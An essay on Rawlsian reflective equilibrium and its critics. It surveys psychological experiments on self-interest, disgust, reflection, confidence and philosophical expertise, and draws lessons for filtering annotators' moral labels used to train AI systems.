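In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt separated how strongly a person believes something from how much reason there is to believe it. Rawls's method starts from strong beliefs. Brandt saw no reason to think that strongly held moral beliefs are likely to be true, and without such a reason, making them consistent adds nothing. In a passage Weissbord quotes, he asked, "Is one coherent set of fictions supposed to be better than another?" He thought the method might only reshuffle prejudices.

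An example with witnesses shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the odds that a suspect was at the scene are even, and ten witnesses who have never met all say he was there. If each is 1.5 times as likely to say so when it is true as when it is false, their agreement raises the odds to about 58 to 1, because 1.5 to the tenth power is about 58. If each is equally likely to say so whether or not it is true, the odds stay even however many witnesses agree. If all ten heard the story from one neighbour, their agreement adds little to the neighbour's word.

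Coherence can strongly support many judgments that are each only slightly credible, but the judgments must have some credibility to begin with and be at least partly independent. Brandt denied that anyone had shown that moral judgments have this initial credibility. Singer's worry about upbringing suggests that they may not be independent enough, since one childhood can produce hundreds of moral convictions that support each other.

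Rawls's conditions do not answer this. One of them is confidence, which Brandt refused to count as evidence. Calm and impartiality are more useful because they remove known causes of error, but the remaining judgments will be reliable only if something else leads people towards correct answers.

Coherence still has some value, because an inconsistent set of beliefs must contain at least one mistake. Once a person removes the contradiction, her beliefs can all be true. DePaul's reply to Brandt in *Intuitionism, Reliability and Reflective Equilibrium* was similarly modest. He defended reflective equilibrium as the only method that leads to rational moral beliefs, without guaranteeing that it leads to true theories.

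Brandt wanted people to step outside their own moral tradition and evaluate it from there. His alternative was to test desires by repeatedly confronting them with vivid, relevant information, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. But upbringing shapes desires too, and a desire that persists through this process might still be a product of the tradition Brandt wanted to escape.

### Copp: the charge of conservatism

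David Copp pressed the charge of conservatism in a 1985 essay, *Considered Judgments and Moral Justification*. The charge is that the method uses moral opinions to test moral theories simply because people already hold them. A theory that contradicts most of what its readers believe starts at a disadvantage, even if nothing else supports their beliefs. In the town that disapproves of working mothers, someone who proposed equal duties for both parents would have her proposal tested against the very judgments she was criticising.

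According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Copp also thought the standard changes over time. Suppose a woman at thirty sees nothing wrong with eating meat and at fifty condemns it, having learned no new facts. If she was in equilibrium both times, the method seems to justify both views. Rawls had accepted that something like this could happen and set the question aside.

Defenders reply that considered judgments are only "provisional fixed points" and that reflection may change a person's outlook radically, even bringing about a moral conversion. If the charge is that the method forbids large changes, this answers it. But principles and theories affect the outcome only if the person finds them convincing, so someone whom no argument moves can go through the whole process and keep every prejudice.

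Eggleston (2010), in *Practical Equilibrium*, proposes another way to loosen the tie between theory and intuition. He thinks a theory can be acceptable even if it contradicts some of a person's intuitions, as long as it implies that she should have them. Utilitarianism implies that punishing an innocent person could be right in some extreme case. It might also imply that people should find the idea horrifying, because people who do cause less harm overall. On this view an intuition can be worth keeping without being true, and the same might be true of a moral label.

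### Daniels's reply

Daniels, in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium and Theory Acceptance in Ethics* (1979), blamed much of the trouble on the idea that a moral theory consists only of judgments and the principles that account for them. On that view, only the judgments support the principles, so a defender has to claim special authority for the judgments. Daniels made no such claim. In his account, Rawls's conditions remove obvious sources of error, and most of the correction comes later, from background theories.

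For Rawls these include theories of what persons are, what makes a procedure fair, how societies work, and what morality is for. Their support for the principles must be partly independent of the judgments the principles already fit. Suppose the townspeople defend their view of working mothers with a theory that nature gave women a special duty to stay near their children. If they believe the theory only because they already disapprove of such mothers, it adds no support. If it rests on claims about child development, research can disprove it, and the disapproval loses its defence. Daniels thought any judgment could be revised in this way, even the judgment that it is wrong to inflict pain gratuitously, although to give that one up we might have to imagine people very unlike those we know.

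Daniels also argued that Brandt's demand came too early, before moral theory was well developed. Scientists can now explain why a dial reading deserves trust, by describing how light carries the image to the eye and when eyes go wrong. But people relied on their eyes long before anyone had such theories, and they built the theories from what they saw. A moral theory in wide equilibrium should eventually provide a similar account of moral judgments, explaining what kind of fact, if any, they concern and why people can judge it reliably. In a paper on Brandt, Daniels acknowledged that those who test theories against common moral judgments had been "hard pressed" to provide credentials for those judgments.

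Weissbord doubts that background theories can provide this much support, because they rest partly on considered judgments themselves. Daniels says people might reject such a theory if it failed "feasibility testing", which he does not explain, if it conflicted with more plausible theories, or if it led to principles they could not accept. The last two tests only compare beliefs with other beliefs, which is what Brandt had complained about. The objection is weaker when a background theory makes factual claims, such as claims about child development, and stronger when it concerns the nature of persons or the purpose of morality. A background theory can also lead someone to give up a better belief. Fanselow mentions a person who judges it wrong to torture infants and unloved animals but accepts a theory on which only rational beings matter morally, and who could make the two consistent by giving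 up the judgment.

Singer accepted that the wide version escapes his objection if it allows people to reject all their ordinary moral beliefs. But he argued that it would then no longer be a distinctive method, because it would include every other way of arguing about ethics. Schmidt replies that it still excludes any approach that treats some beliefs as beyond question. That is true, but few philosophers now claim such certainty, so the method rules out little that they would want to do.

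Daniels could defend weak conditions on initial judgments because people would later test those judgments against rival principles, arguments and background theories. Developers who filter moral labels and train a model on the rest usually skip that testing, so they can't easily rely on his defence. For example, no one showed the crowdworkers behind Delphi's labels the best case against their verdicts and asked whether they still held them.

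### Does the comparison with observation hold?

Singer thought the analogy between moral and scientific theories was mistaken. He argued that scientists cannot discard an observation without explaining what might have gone wrong, because they are trying to explain a world that exists independently of their beliefs. A moral theory is meant to establish what people ought to do, and it could conflict with every common intuition and still be the best theory. Rawls had noticed part of this difference himself. In a passage he cut from the revised edition, he wrote that nobody can change the motions of the planets to suit a more attractive theory, but people may change their moral judgments once they see the principles behind them.

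The early telescope shows how people can come to trust new observations. In 1609 Galileo let Venetian senators use his telescope to look at ships too distant to see with the naked eye. Some time later the ships came into view. The senators could tell that the telescope worked without a theory of optics, and it would have failed the test if the ships had not appeared.

Philosophers have not agreed on a check for moral judgments comparable to the ships. Hare proposed the logic of moral language and Brandt proposed desires that survive exposure to the facts, but these standards are as controversial as the judgments they would check. Weissbord quotes Daniels's suggestion that people may agree on many moral questions because some of their shared background theories are roughly true. A common upbringing would also produce agreement. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how independently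 people reached their views, as with the ten witnesses.

The comparison works better for the factual beliefs that many moral judgments depend on. If someone opposes a vaccine because he thinks it causes infertility, medical evidence can show that he is wrong, whatever his moral views. Evidence cannot settle whether a parent may refuse a safe vaccine for a child in the same way.

Daniels therefore seems right that the lack of an initial proof of reliability is no reason to discard moral judgments. But we trust observation reports because they passed tests they could have failed, and we can't trust moral judgments on the same grounds while nobody agrees on how to test them. How much this matters depends on what counts as an error. For someone who believes in moral truth, Brandt's demand is still unmet. Rawls, however, said in 1974 that his inquiry was "a kind of psychology" and did not presuppose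 objective moral truths. If an error is only a judgment that the person who made it would reject on reflection, wide reflection is itself the test, and the man who left the church is mistaken about suicide only if he would change his mind after hearing the arguments.

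## From 1995: experiments test the conditions one by one

Psychologists can test whether the conditions Rawls thought harmful change people's moral judgments, even though philosophers have not agreed on a way to check whether a moral judgment is true. They give the same case to two groups, only one of which is under the condition, and compare the answers. If people with something to gain answer differently from people with nothing to gain, the stake has distorted at least some of the answers, and a filter that drops interested judges will remove some error. The filter discards judgments without any benefit if both groups give the same answers.

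Most of these researchers were studying lawsuits, disgust or philosophical method, and did not set out to test Rawls's conditions. Together, their experiments cover five of the conditions, some much better than others.

### Something to gain

*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) used a Texas lawsuit in which a motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000 after a collision. Pairs of students read the same 27 pages of testimony. Each student guessed what a real judge had awarded, with a small bonus for accuracy, and named the settlement that a neutral third party would consider fair. The pair then had half an hour to settle while legal costs mounted. If they failed, the judge's figure of $30,560 applied.

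The researchers varied only when students learned which side they were on. Some learned it before they read the testimony. Others learned it after they had read everything and written down both judgments, so they judged roughly as Rawls wanted, knowing the facts and having no side to favour. Autor (2006) explains in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* that the experiment was designed this way because it is easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate afterwards.

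The students who knew their side from the start gave self-serving answers. Landeo (2014) reports in *Law and Economics and Tort Litigation Institutions* that plaintiffs and defendants in this group differed significantly about both the fair settlement and the judge's likely award. They also settled less often and took longer than students who learned their side late. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory. Students again settled less often when they knew their side first, but the effect was much smaller, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still counted the replication as a success, partly because the way students weighed the arguments for their own side accounted for the whole drop in settlements.

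Settlement also depends on how people bargain, so it only indirectly measures what they judge fair. An older experiment, described in *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), asked about fairness directly. People heard that one person had worked seven hours for $25 and had to say what another deserved for working ten. On average, those who had worked the ten hours themselves thought $35.24 was fair, while those who had worked the seven hours thought $30.29 was.

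People can also become partial without standing to gain anything. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, studied 391 law students who took part in a mock Supreme Court argument about insider trading. The instructor randomly assigned each student to be counsel for the government, counsel for the defendant, or a justice. Afterwards, the students predicted in an anonymous survey who would win the real case. More than half of the government's counsel predicted a government victory, compared with fewer than a fifth of the defendant's counsel, and the justices fell in between. Most of the students had held their role for 40 minutes or less. Predicting a court's decision is different from making a moral judgment, but the result suggests that Rawls's condition is too narrow, because it disqualifies judges who would profit from a verdict and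 would not have excluded any of these students.

Rawls expected competent judges to know their own biases and allow for them, but the evidence is discouraging. In two of his classes, Spamann reminded half the students that they had been advocates and should now answer as neutral observers, and this had no detectable effect. Babcock and colleagues had earlier told litigants about the bias, which did not help either. The litigants expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune. A landlord who labels disputes over deposits could sincerely promise to be fair and still favour landlords.

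One method that did work was having people write down the weaknesses in their own case before negotiating. Babcock and colleagues tested it on 49 pairs of business students negotiating over the motorcycle accident, half of whom were asked to do this. Only 4% of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35% of the others. The average gap between what plaintiffs and defendants expected from the judge was $4,676, compared with $21,783 for the others. The sample was small, and the instructions told students that disputants tend to be overoptimistic, so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Landeo's review finds that the bias generally persists despite experience and attempts to reduce it.

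The condition on self-interest is worth keeping because it removes a real error, and an operator can often check from outside whether an annotator meets it. The experiments also suggest that excluding an annotator with a stake in the outcome is safer than asking him to be neutral, and that an operator should look at which side an annotator has taken as well as what he stands to gain.

### Calm

Rawls wanted to exclude judgments people make while upset or frightened. Psychologists have mostly tested this condition with disgust, because a bad smell can cause disgust without anyone having done wrong. Anger is harder to separate from the moral question, since people usually become angry at some offence.

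In one early experiment, researchers hypnotised people to feel disgust whenever they read an ordinary word such as "often". The participants then judged an act more harshly if its description contained their word. In another, people condemned various acts more severely after researchers sprayed a foul smell in the room. Findings like these supported the theory that moral judgments come from quick emotional reactions and that people add the reasons afterwards.

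Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, collected every such experiment they could find, including 20 unpublished ones. The experiments had 5,102 participants in total. Across 50 effect sizes, disgust made judgments harsher by an average of 0.11 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people's answers vary). At that effect size, a randomly chosen disgusted participant would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen undisgusted one about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if disgust had no effect.

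Even this figure is probably too high. The published experiments averaged 0.17 and the unpublished ones 0.03, which suggests that researchers and journals tended to leave out null results. When Landy and Goodwin applied a standard statistical correction for missing studies, the estimate fell to −0.01, with a plausible range from −0.12 to 0.10. Nearly all the experiments had checked that participants felt disgusted, so a failure to induce disgust, the most likely excuse for a null result, does not explain this one. Tastes and smells had the strongest effects, so a foul-smelling room might still matter slightly.

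Lasting differences between people may matter more than passing moods. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined 512 results from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23 between how easily someone is disgusted in general and how harshly they judge. That accounts for about 5% of the variation in harshness. It is not clear what explains the correlation. Landy and Goodwin point out that harsh people may notice more of other people's dirty habits, or that political outlook may influence both traits. But if squeamishness does make people harsher, requiring annotators to be calm when they judge will not remove the effect, because squeamish people remain squeamish when calm.

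These experiments tested feelings unrelated to the act being judged, such as disgust at a smell. Rawls also had in mind emotions about the act itself, such as a burglary victim's anger at burglars. Landy and Goodwin mention one experiment in which an irritating noise made people harsher about harm and unfairness, but a single result should carry little weight after what happened to the disgust findings. For now, a filter on annotators' unrelated moods would remove very little. A filter on strong emotion about the case itself might remove more, but many of the people it caught would also have a personal stake, so the first condition would already have excluded them.

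### Time to reflect

Researchers have found it hard to show that people judge better when they stop to think. Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, tried to put people in a reflective state with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Participants who took the test before considering moral dilemmas gave more utilitarian answers, meaning they were more willing to accept harm to one person to save several.

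FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two failed attempts to repeat that study, by Cova and colleagues in 2018 and by Boyce and colleagues in 2023. More recent research suggests that reflection may even push people the other way. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports a study in which people who thought about the reasons for their choices became more sensitive to moral rules, but no more sensitive to consequences.

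Neither finding would have settled whether reflection reduces error. Philosophers disagree about whether the utilitarian answer to such dilemmas is correct, so an experiment that moves people towards or away from it shows only that they changed their minds. To test for improvement, researchers need a mistake that nearly everyone would recognise.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested for such a mistake in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection* (2015). They gave professional philosophers and other academics a version of a puzzle about an epidemic that threatens 600 lives. One programme will save 200 people for certain, and another has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Most people choose the certain option. But when the first programme is described as one under which 400 people will die, most prefer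 to gamble, although the outcomes are the same. Psychologists call this a framing effect. The researchers made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to use the delay to consider other versions of the case and other ways of describing it, but the wording affected them just as much as it affected the others.

The lecture notes *Against Reflective Equilibrium?* offer a possible explanation. On this account, moral judgments that a person has not inferred from anything else come from mental processes that give up accuracy for speed. These processes work well enough in ordinary situations but fail in some unfamiliar ones. Waiting five minutes before reporting a judgment does not change the process that produced it. The notes acknowledge that the evidence for dividing the mind into fast and slow processes is disputed, and that the fast ones may be better at learning than the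 argument assumes.

Rawls could have replied that his 1951 conditions exclude the epidemic puzzle before anyone has to reflect on it, because they admit only verdicts on real and familiar conflicts. The objections in the notes are that people often can't tell which situations are unfamiliar in the relevant way, and that they need a moral theory least for the cases they already handle well.

A minimum answering time may still catch annotators who click without reading, but any further benefit probably depends on what people do with the time. The litigants who wrote down the weaknesses in their own case had a specific task, while the philosophers received only general encouragement. But the two experiments dealt with different biases, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

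### Certainty

In 1951 Rawls required the judge to feel certain, and in 1971 he still excluded hesitant judgments. Jennifer Wright's *On Intuitional Stability* (2010) tested whether confidence is a useful sign. Earlier researchers had found that people's answers to some philosophical puzzles depend on which puzzle they have just read. In one puzzle, a man's brain, unknown to him, has been altered so that his beliefs about the temperature are always accurate. Whether people say he knows the temperature depends partly on whether they have just considered a clear case of knowledge or of guessing.

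Wright found that this happened mainly with the difficult puzzles. People gave the same answers to the clear cases whatever came before them, and they were more confident about those answers. An operator who asked annotators how sure they were of each answer, and gave less weight to the unsure ones, would therefore probably get labels that depended less on the order of the questions.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman's results are less encouraging. Participants who said they had held a stable opinion on the issue before the experiment were swayed by the framing and order of the cases as much as everyone else. The two findings are compatible if confidence mostly shows which cases are easy. Confidence could then help an operator tell easy questions from hard ones, without helping much to tell reliable people from unreliable ones.

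Confidence also depends on what people have been thinking about. Babcock and colleagues cite research in which people became less overconfident after listing arguments against their own predictions. An operator who uses confidence ratings should perhaps ask for them after the annotator has written down the best objection to her verdict. Even then, a stable and confident verdict may reflect only the annotator's upbringing, as Singer warned.

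### Competence

Rawls required competent judges to have only ordinary intelligence, knowledge and reasonableness, but many philosophers have been tempted to set the standard higher. When experiments showed that irrelevant details affect ordinary people's moral intuitions, some philosophers replied that this was no reason to distrust their own, because years of training had made them better at judging such cases. This reply became known as the expertise defence.

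In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested whether the order in which philosophers read moral cases affects their judgments. The cases included the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone acts. In one version, a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In another, he can stop it only by pushing someone into its path. People tend to judge the diversion more harshly if they read about the pushing first. The order should make no difference, especially to people who have taught the problem for years, but it affected professional philosophers about as much as other academics and people outside universities.

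The order in which the philosophers read the cases also substantially affected whether they afterward accepted general principles such as the doctrine of double effect, which holds that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. This order effect is a problem for Rawls's procedure, which relies on principles to correct mistaken judgments. A philosopher who adjusts her principle to fit a distorted judgment will carry the distortion over to the next case.

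Other experiments have found similar weaknesses. In *Moral Intuitions: Are Philosophers Experts?* (2013), Kevin Tobia, Wesley Buckwalter and Stephen Stich used a case in which a traveller can save a group of prisoners by shooting one of them. Some participants read that the traveller was a man called Jim, and others read that they themselves were the traveller. The change affected the judgments of both philosophers and non-philosophers, but in opposite directions. Training had apparently changed the philosophers' intuitions without making them more consistent.

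The most favourable evidence for experts comes from *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2022), in which Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested specialist ethicists and laypeople for five well-known biases. Some of the biases affected the ethicists too, though in some cases the ethicists did slightly better than the laypeople. Horvath and Wiegmann concluded that this was too little to support the expertise defence as philosophers usually state it.

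Philosophers may still have a different kind of moral expertise. In *How moral philosophers can help society*, Mintz-Woo (2025) distinguishes two kinds of moral expert. A strong expert knows which moral position is correct and draws true conclusions from it. A weak expert knows several positions that might be correct and can work out what follows from each. Suppose someone believes that killing a person is always wrong. A weak expert can show that this belief rules out killing in self-defence, and leave the person to decide whether to keep it. Mintz-Woo argues that philosophers are well placed to do this, but he does not assume that their moral beliefs are truer than other people's. Philosophers disagree widely, and even if some group did have truer beliefs, nobody has a generally reliable way to identify it.

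Skill at drawing out implications helps philosophers build and criticise arguments and write the criteria developers use to grade AI systems, but it gives an operator little reason to prefer a philosopher's quick verdict on a described act. However, these experiments tested training in philosophy, not Rawls's most demanding requirement, which was a sympathetic knowledge of the interests at stake. A trained ethicist may still know little about how an eviction affects a family.

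On this evidence, an operator with a limited budget should spend most of it on finding out whose side annotators are on. Asking how confident they are is cheap and probably worth doing. Checking their mood, making them wait before answering and requiring philosophy degrees would remove much less error.

### Errors that affect both versions

All these experiments depend on comparing answers that ought to match. Spamann explains that he could not call any single prediction biased, because nobody knew the true probability that the government would win its case. But there is only one true probability, so if the two groups of advocates differ systematically, at least one group must be wrong. He adds in a footnote that both groups might share a further bias, for example against plaintiffs, which the comparison would not reveal.

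A little algebra shows why. Suppose people rate how wrong an act is in version A or version B of an experiment. Let m be the rating that the act deserves, c an error that affects both versions equally, and b an error that depends on the version:

rating in A = m + c + b_A

rating in B = m + c + b_B

difference = b_A − b_B

Both m and c cancel out, so the experiment measures the difference between the two b terms and gives no information about c, however large c is.

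In the earlier example, nearly everyone in a town disapproves of mothers who work far from home. Suppose such a mother deserves a rating of 0 out of 10 for wrongness, common prejudice adds 4 points, and a foul smell adds another half point. A researcher who asks townspeople about her in a smelly room and a clean one will get average ratings of 4.5 and 4. The researcher will correctly report that disgust has a small effect, but will miss the 4 points of prejudice because they were present in both rooms.

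She could find the prejudice if she instead described a mother to half the townspeople and a father to the other half. The 4 points would then appear as a difference between the groups. But to design this experiment, she has to suspect the prejudice already. She also has to assume that the two versions deserve the same answer. Almost everyone accepts that assumption when the versions differ only in a smell or the order of questions. Many of the townspeople would reject it for mothers and fathers, because they think mothers have special duties. The experiment would show them only that they judge mothers more harshly, which they already knew and consider right.

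For some prejudices, it is hard to find a second version of a story that would reveal them. A researcher might replace a pig with a dog in a story about slaughter to identify people who care about one animal and not the other. But people who care about neither will give matching answers, so the comparison won't reveal a prejudice against both. She could replace the pig with a child, but nearly everyone would say the two cases are different, and the experiment cannot show whether they are right.

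A difference between two versions also does not show which answer is mistaken. In the experiment on pay, equal hourly pay would have given the ten-hour worker $35.71. The people who had worked ten hours came within 50 cents of that figure, although a high answer favored them. Equal hourly pay may not be the right standard, but anyone who accepts it should conclude that the people who had worked seven hours made most of the error.

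For the same reason, when a difference between people disappears, that does not prove they have become accurate. When the litigants listed the weaknesses in their own cases, the two sides came to expect similar awards, but they could have agreed just as closely if both had expected $20,000 too much. The researchers could compare the guesses with the judge's actual figure, whereas no one has an equivalent figure for most moral questions. The same limit applies to asking one person the same question twice, as later studies did with questions about who should receive a donated kidney.

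## 2010 to 2022: whether a filter can exclude unreasonable judgments

Someone can meet every condition for a considered judgment in *A Theory of Justice* and still make an appalling judgment. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath based an objection to Rawls on this point in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010). Their example is the judgment "One is morally required to occasionally kill randomly". A hypothetical woman, Vera, could believe this without being angry or afraid. She could also feel sure, want to judge correctly, and have nothing to gain from the killings.

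Rechnitzer and Schmidt (2022), in *Reflective Equilibrium Is Enough*, reconstruct the argument before replying to it. Applied to Vera, it runs roughly as follows:

1. Her judgment counts as a considered judgment, because Rawls's conditions concern only the way she reached it and the state she was in.
2. She can look for principles that fit the judgment and give up every belief that conflicts with it, until all her beliefs fit together.
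3. The judgment is as unreasonable at the end as it was at the start, so reaching equilibrium does not make a judgment reasonable.
4. To keep it out, the method would have to accept only starting judgments that already have something in their favour.
5. Reflective equilibrium cannot identify those judgments, because Vera needs them before she begins. Some other kind of justification has to do that, and it would then be doing the important work.

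Brandt had already required that starting judgments have some credibility of their own. Kelly and McGrath conclude that the interesting questions are what gives a judgment that credibility and how people can recognise it, and that the search for coherence matters much less.

They contrast Vera with a biologist who starts with baseless assumptions about fruit flies. Applying the best scientific methods correctly will force him to correct his assumptions, but they see nothing in reflective equilibrium that would force Vera to correct hers. They think people overlook the problem because philosophers illustrate considered judgments with sensible examples, such as Rawls's claim that racial discrimination is unjust. That judgment is reasonable, but not because it meets Rawls's conditions.

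The problem also arises in less strange cases than Vera's. In *The methodological irrelevance of reflective equilibrium*, McPherson (2015) points out that some ordinary people firmly endorse the gambler's fallacy, believing, for example, that a coin is due to land tails after a run of heads. They can be calm and confident and have no money on the result.

### Conditions on process and conditions on content

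McPherson thinks Rawls would have told people almost nothing by adding that a considered judgment must be reasonable. Nearly everyone who believes that moral inquiry can succeed agrees that it should start from reasonable judgments, but they disagree about which judgments are reasonable.

Rawls's defenders therefore face a dilemma. If they set conditions on how a person reached a judgment, others can apply those conditions without settling any moral question, but Vera passes. If they set conditions on the judgment's content, they can exclude her, but they must already know which moral judgments are unacceptable, which is what they hoped to learn from the procedure. Rawls avoided conditions on content in 1951, when he refused to select judges by their verdicts.

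Two other kinds of condition might seem to solve the problem. One is agreement among judges, which Rawls required in 1951. The other is a condition on form, such as requiring a person's judgments to be consistent and not to rest on arbitrary distinctions. The table applies all four kinds to Vera and to the town that condemns mothers, but not fathers, for working far from home.

| Kind of condition | What someone needs to know to apply it | Vera | The townspeople |
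|---|---|---|---|
| Process: calm, confident, no stake | How the person came to judge | Passes | Pass |
| Agreement: other competent judges concur | Other people's verdicts | Fails | Pass, if the other judges share their upbringing |
| Form: consistent, no arbitrary distinctions | Logic, and which distinctions are arbitrary | Probably passes | Pass, unless the distinction between mothers and fathers is arbitrary |
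| Content: the verdict is acceptable | Which verdicts are wrong | Fails | Fail, if whoever applies the condition already rejects their verdict |

Requiring agreement excludes Vera only because hardly anyone shares her view. The feminist philosopher Jaggar described the same limit in science in *Love and Knowledge* (1989). When other researchers repeat a study, they tend to cancel out one investigator's unusual values, but not the values all the investigators share.

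A condition on form works better against a belief that McPherson borrows from Derek Parfit, that pain is bad unless it falls on a future Tuesday, because almost everyone regards the day of the week as arbitrary. The townspeople would deny that the difference between a mother and a father is arbitrary, and a critic who insists otherwise is making a moral judgment about content.

McPherson adds that Rawls's method already overrules people by requiring consistency and discarding judgments by those who stand to gain, whether or not they accept these rules. He sees no principled reason to stop there and leave everything else to the person's own convictions. He seems right that the stopping point is arbitrary, but going further requires using moral premises openly and defending them. That is easy in Vera's case, because nobody needs a theory to reject random killing. But a filter that removes only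 judgments practically everyone rejects will exclude little that a filter based on agreement would miss.

Rechnitzer and Schmidt contrast Rawls's weak filter with a strong filter, which admits only judgments that people have positive reason to believe. A strong filter could in principle be based only on the process behind a judgment, just as Galileo's senators could trust any report made through a telescope that had passed their test. Without a comparable test for moral judgments, a strong filter on them has to rely at least partly on their content.

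### Can later reflection remove what the filter lets in?

Edward (2022), in *Against evil reflective equilibrium*, argues that Rawls's conditions do constrain the content of moral views. Edward imagines someone whose principle is that in any crowded situation one must kill a few people at random. Anyone who uses Rawls's method presumably thinks that people ought to use it. The method excludes judgments made while frightened, so if people followed the principle, terrified crowds could rarely use the method. Someone who accepts both is therefore recommending a principle that undermines the method she uses to justify it.

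The reply works only against principles that spread a great deal of fear. Vera could require one secret killing every ten years, which would leave almost everyone calm. Edward concedes something like this in a footnote, asking whether evil principles for very unusual situations could still pass the filter. The reply doesn't affect the townspeople's view of working mothers at all, because that view frightens too few people.

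Rechnitzer and Schmidt are not sure that Vera's judgment would meet Rawls's conditions, since she might not accept that someone could kill her at random too. They grant for the sake of argument that it would, but reply that the judgment would be very unlikely to survive the process of reaching a wide equilibrium. Vera would need principles that cover many cases systematically and background theories that support those principles. She would also have to answer the alternatives proposed by people she regards as her equals or as experts. Her judgment conflicts with human rights, with most versions of the Golden Rule and with countless judgments about particular killings, all of which support one another. She can keep it only by making exceptions throughout her other beliefs, which makes her beliefs as a whole less credible. Rechnitzer and Schmidt find it very hard to imagine even one argument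 for random killing whose premises are all plausible.

They also deny that the mere possibility that Vera could succeed discredits the method. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely a particle's position and momentum can both be fixed, also seemed absurd at first. If random killing survived a full comparison with its rivals, Vera could explain why everyone else had been wrong to reject it.

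This answer deals well with the example but less well with the worry behind it. On reflection, people would reject a judgment in favor of random killing because so many of their other beliefs count against it. But the townspeople's beliefs about nature, childhood and family duty all seem to support their verdict on working mothers. The people they regard as experts may share those beliefs, so later reflection may not change the verdict.

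The reply also depends on what it means to give an objection its due weight. Rechnitzer and Schmidt say that Vera may not disregard good reasons against her view without refuting them. McPherson describes a woman called Hapless, who thinks that suffering on a future Tuesday doesn't matter. People tell her that the distinction between Tuesdays and other days is arbitrary, and she listens carefully but remains unmoved. McPherson admits that as a teenager he lost money betting on a probability puzzle after a friend had clearly explained the right answer.

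If due weight means the weight reasons seem to Hapless to have, she has done everything the method requires. If it means the weight they really have, someone else must decide what that is, and the dilemma about content arises again at a later stage. Rechnitzer and Schmidt accept part of this, saying in a footnote that if Vera's judgment did survive, it would be reasonable for her to hold it, although other people could reach a different equilibrium and act on that. McPherson thinks this kind of personal rationality is the wrong standard for ethics if ethics is a shared inquiry, and he compares using it to requiring scientists to take account of every consistent crank.

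McPherson gives two further reasons to doubt that the method helps at all. The first is that the result may depend on the order in which a person meets the arguments. He cites the experiments in which the order of moral cases changed philosophers' judgments. If order also matters over a lifetime of reflection, there may be no single set of principles that a person would accept in equilibrium.

McPherson's other doubt is that seeking a wide equilibrium requires a person to consider every reasonable dispute about method but does not settle any of them. Joshua Greene, for example, has argued that the psychological origins of many rule-based moral judgments discredit them. McPherson thinks the argument fails but is reasonable enough that a person seeking a wide equilibrium has to consider it. If she accepts it, she must discard many of the judgments she began with. The instruction to consider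 all reasonable arguments does not help her decide whether to accept this one.

McPherson concludes that reflective equilibrium is irrelevant to questions of method, which seems too strong. Someone who has to consider rival principles and answer objections will probably drop some mistakes she would otherwise have kept, as the litigants did when they wrote down the weaknesses in their own cases. That is a reason to think the process is useful, but it doesn't show that the process justifies whatever judgments it produces.

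### What a filter throws away

Rechnitzer and Schmidt would add no stronger filter to Rawls's method and would drop even his weak one, because it can remove judgments that people need.

Rechnitzer and Schmidt take their first example from Kelly and McGrath, who consider the judgment that no one should receive less consideration for being a person of colour. A person of colour has a great deal to gain if others accept this judgment, so under Rawls's condition on self-interest she seems to have to set it aside, although she has excellent reason to believe it. Rechnitzer and Schmidt think this reading is uncharitable, since Rawls could have meant only that she should ask whether she would still agree if she were not affected. But they also ask why the immediate judgment "I am being treated unfairly here" should have to pass such a test before anyone considers it. Nobody can tell in advance whether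 it reflects self-interest or a real injustice.

Edward (2022), in *Reflective equilibrium, considered moral judgments, and interests*, thinks a person with a stake in the judgment that it is wrong to fire people for their skin colour can leave that judgment out and still reach it through reflective equilibrium. The person can start from cases in which she has less at stake, such as a university that fires one employee for his weight and another for his tattoo, though neither affects the job. A principle that fits those cases will also forbid firing people for their skin colour.

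That works only if people apply the principle evenly. An employer can agree that nobody should lose a job over an irrelevant trait and still believe that skin colour is relevant. The filter may have removed the testimony of the person best placed to correct him. Edward acknowledges a related worry, that some groups have suffered so much prejudice that they need explicit protection, and says that Rawls's philosophy seems unsuited to providing it.

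The bargaining experiments found that people with a stake in the outcome often judge inaccurately, but such people also frequently know more about the matter. If an operator excludes all landlords and tenants from judging disputes about deposits, the remaining annotators may never have rented or let a home. Rawls's 1951 wording does less damage here than his later version because it would let a tenant judge another tenant's case. A panel with equal numbers of landlords and tenants would keep both groups' knowledge and partly offset their leanings, though not any prejudice they share.

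Requiring judges to be calm can also remove evidence. Jaggar uses the term "outlaw emotions" for feelings that conflict with what a society expects, such as a person of colour's anger at a racist joke that others find funny. She argues that such feelings may be the first sign of an injustice nobody has yet described. A woman who is uneasy at her colleagues' sexual remarks may at first think she is being prudish, and recognise the problem only when she finds that other women feel the same.

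Jaggar also thinks the ideal of the dispassionate judge favours those in power. People in subordinate groups have more to protest about, and the more forcefully they protest, the more emotional they seem and the easier they are to dismiss. A filter that excludes judgments made with strong emotion could therefore remove more labels given by people a practice harms than by people who benefit from it.

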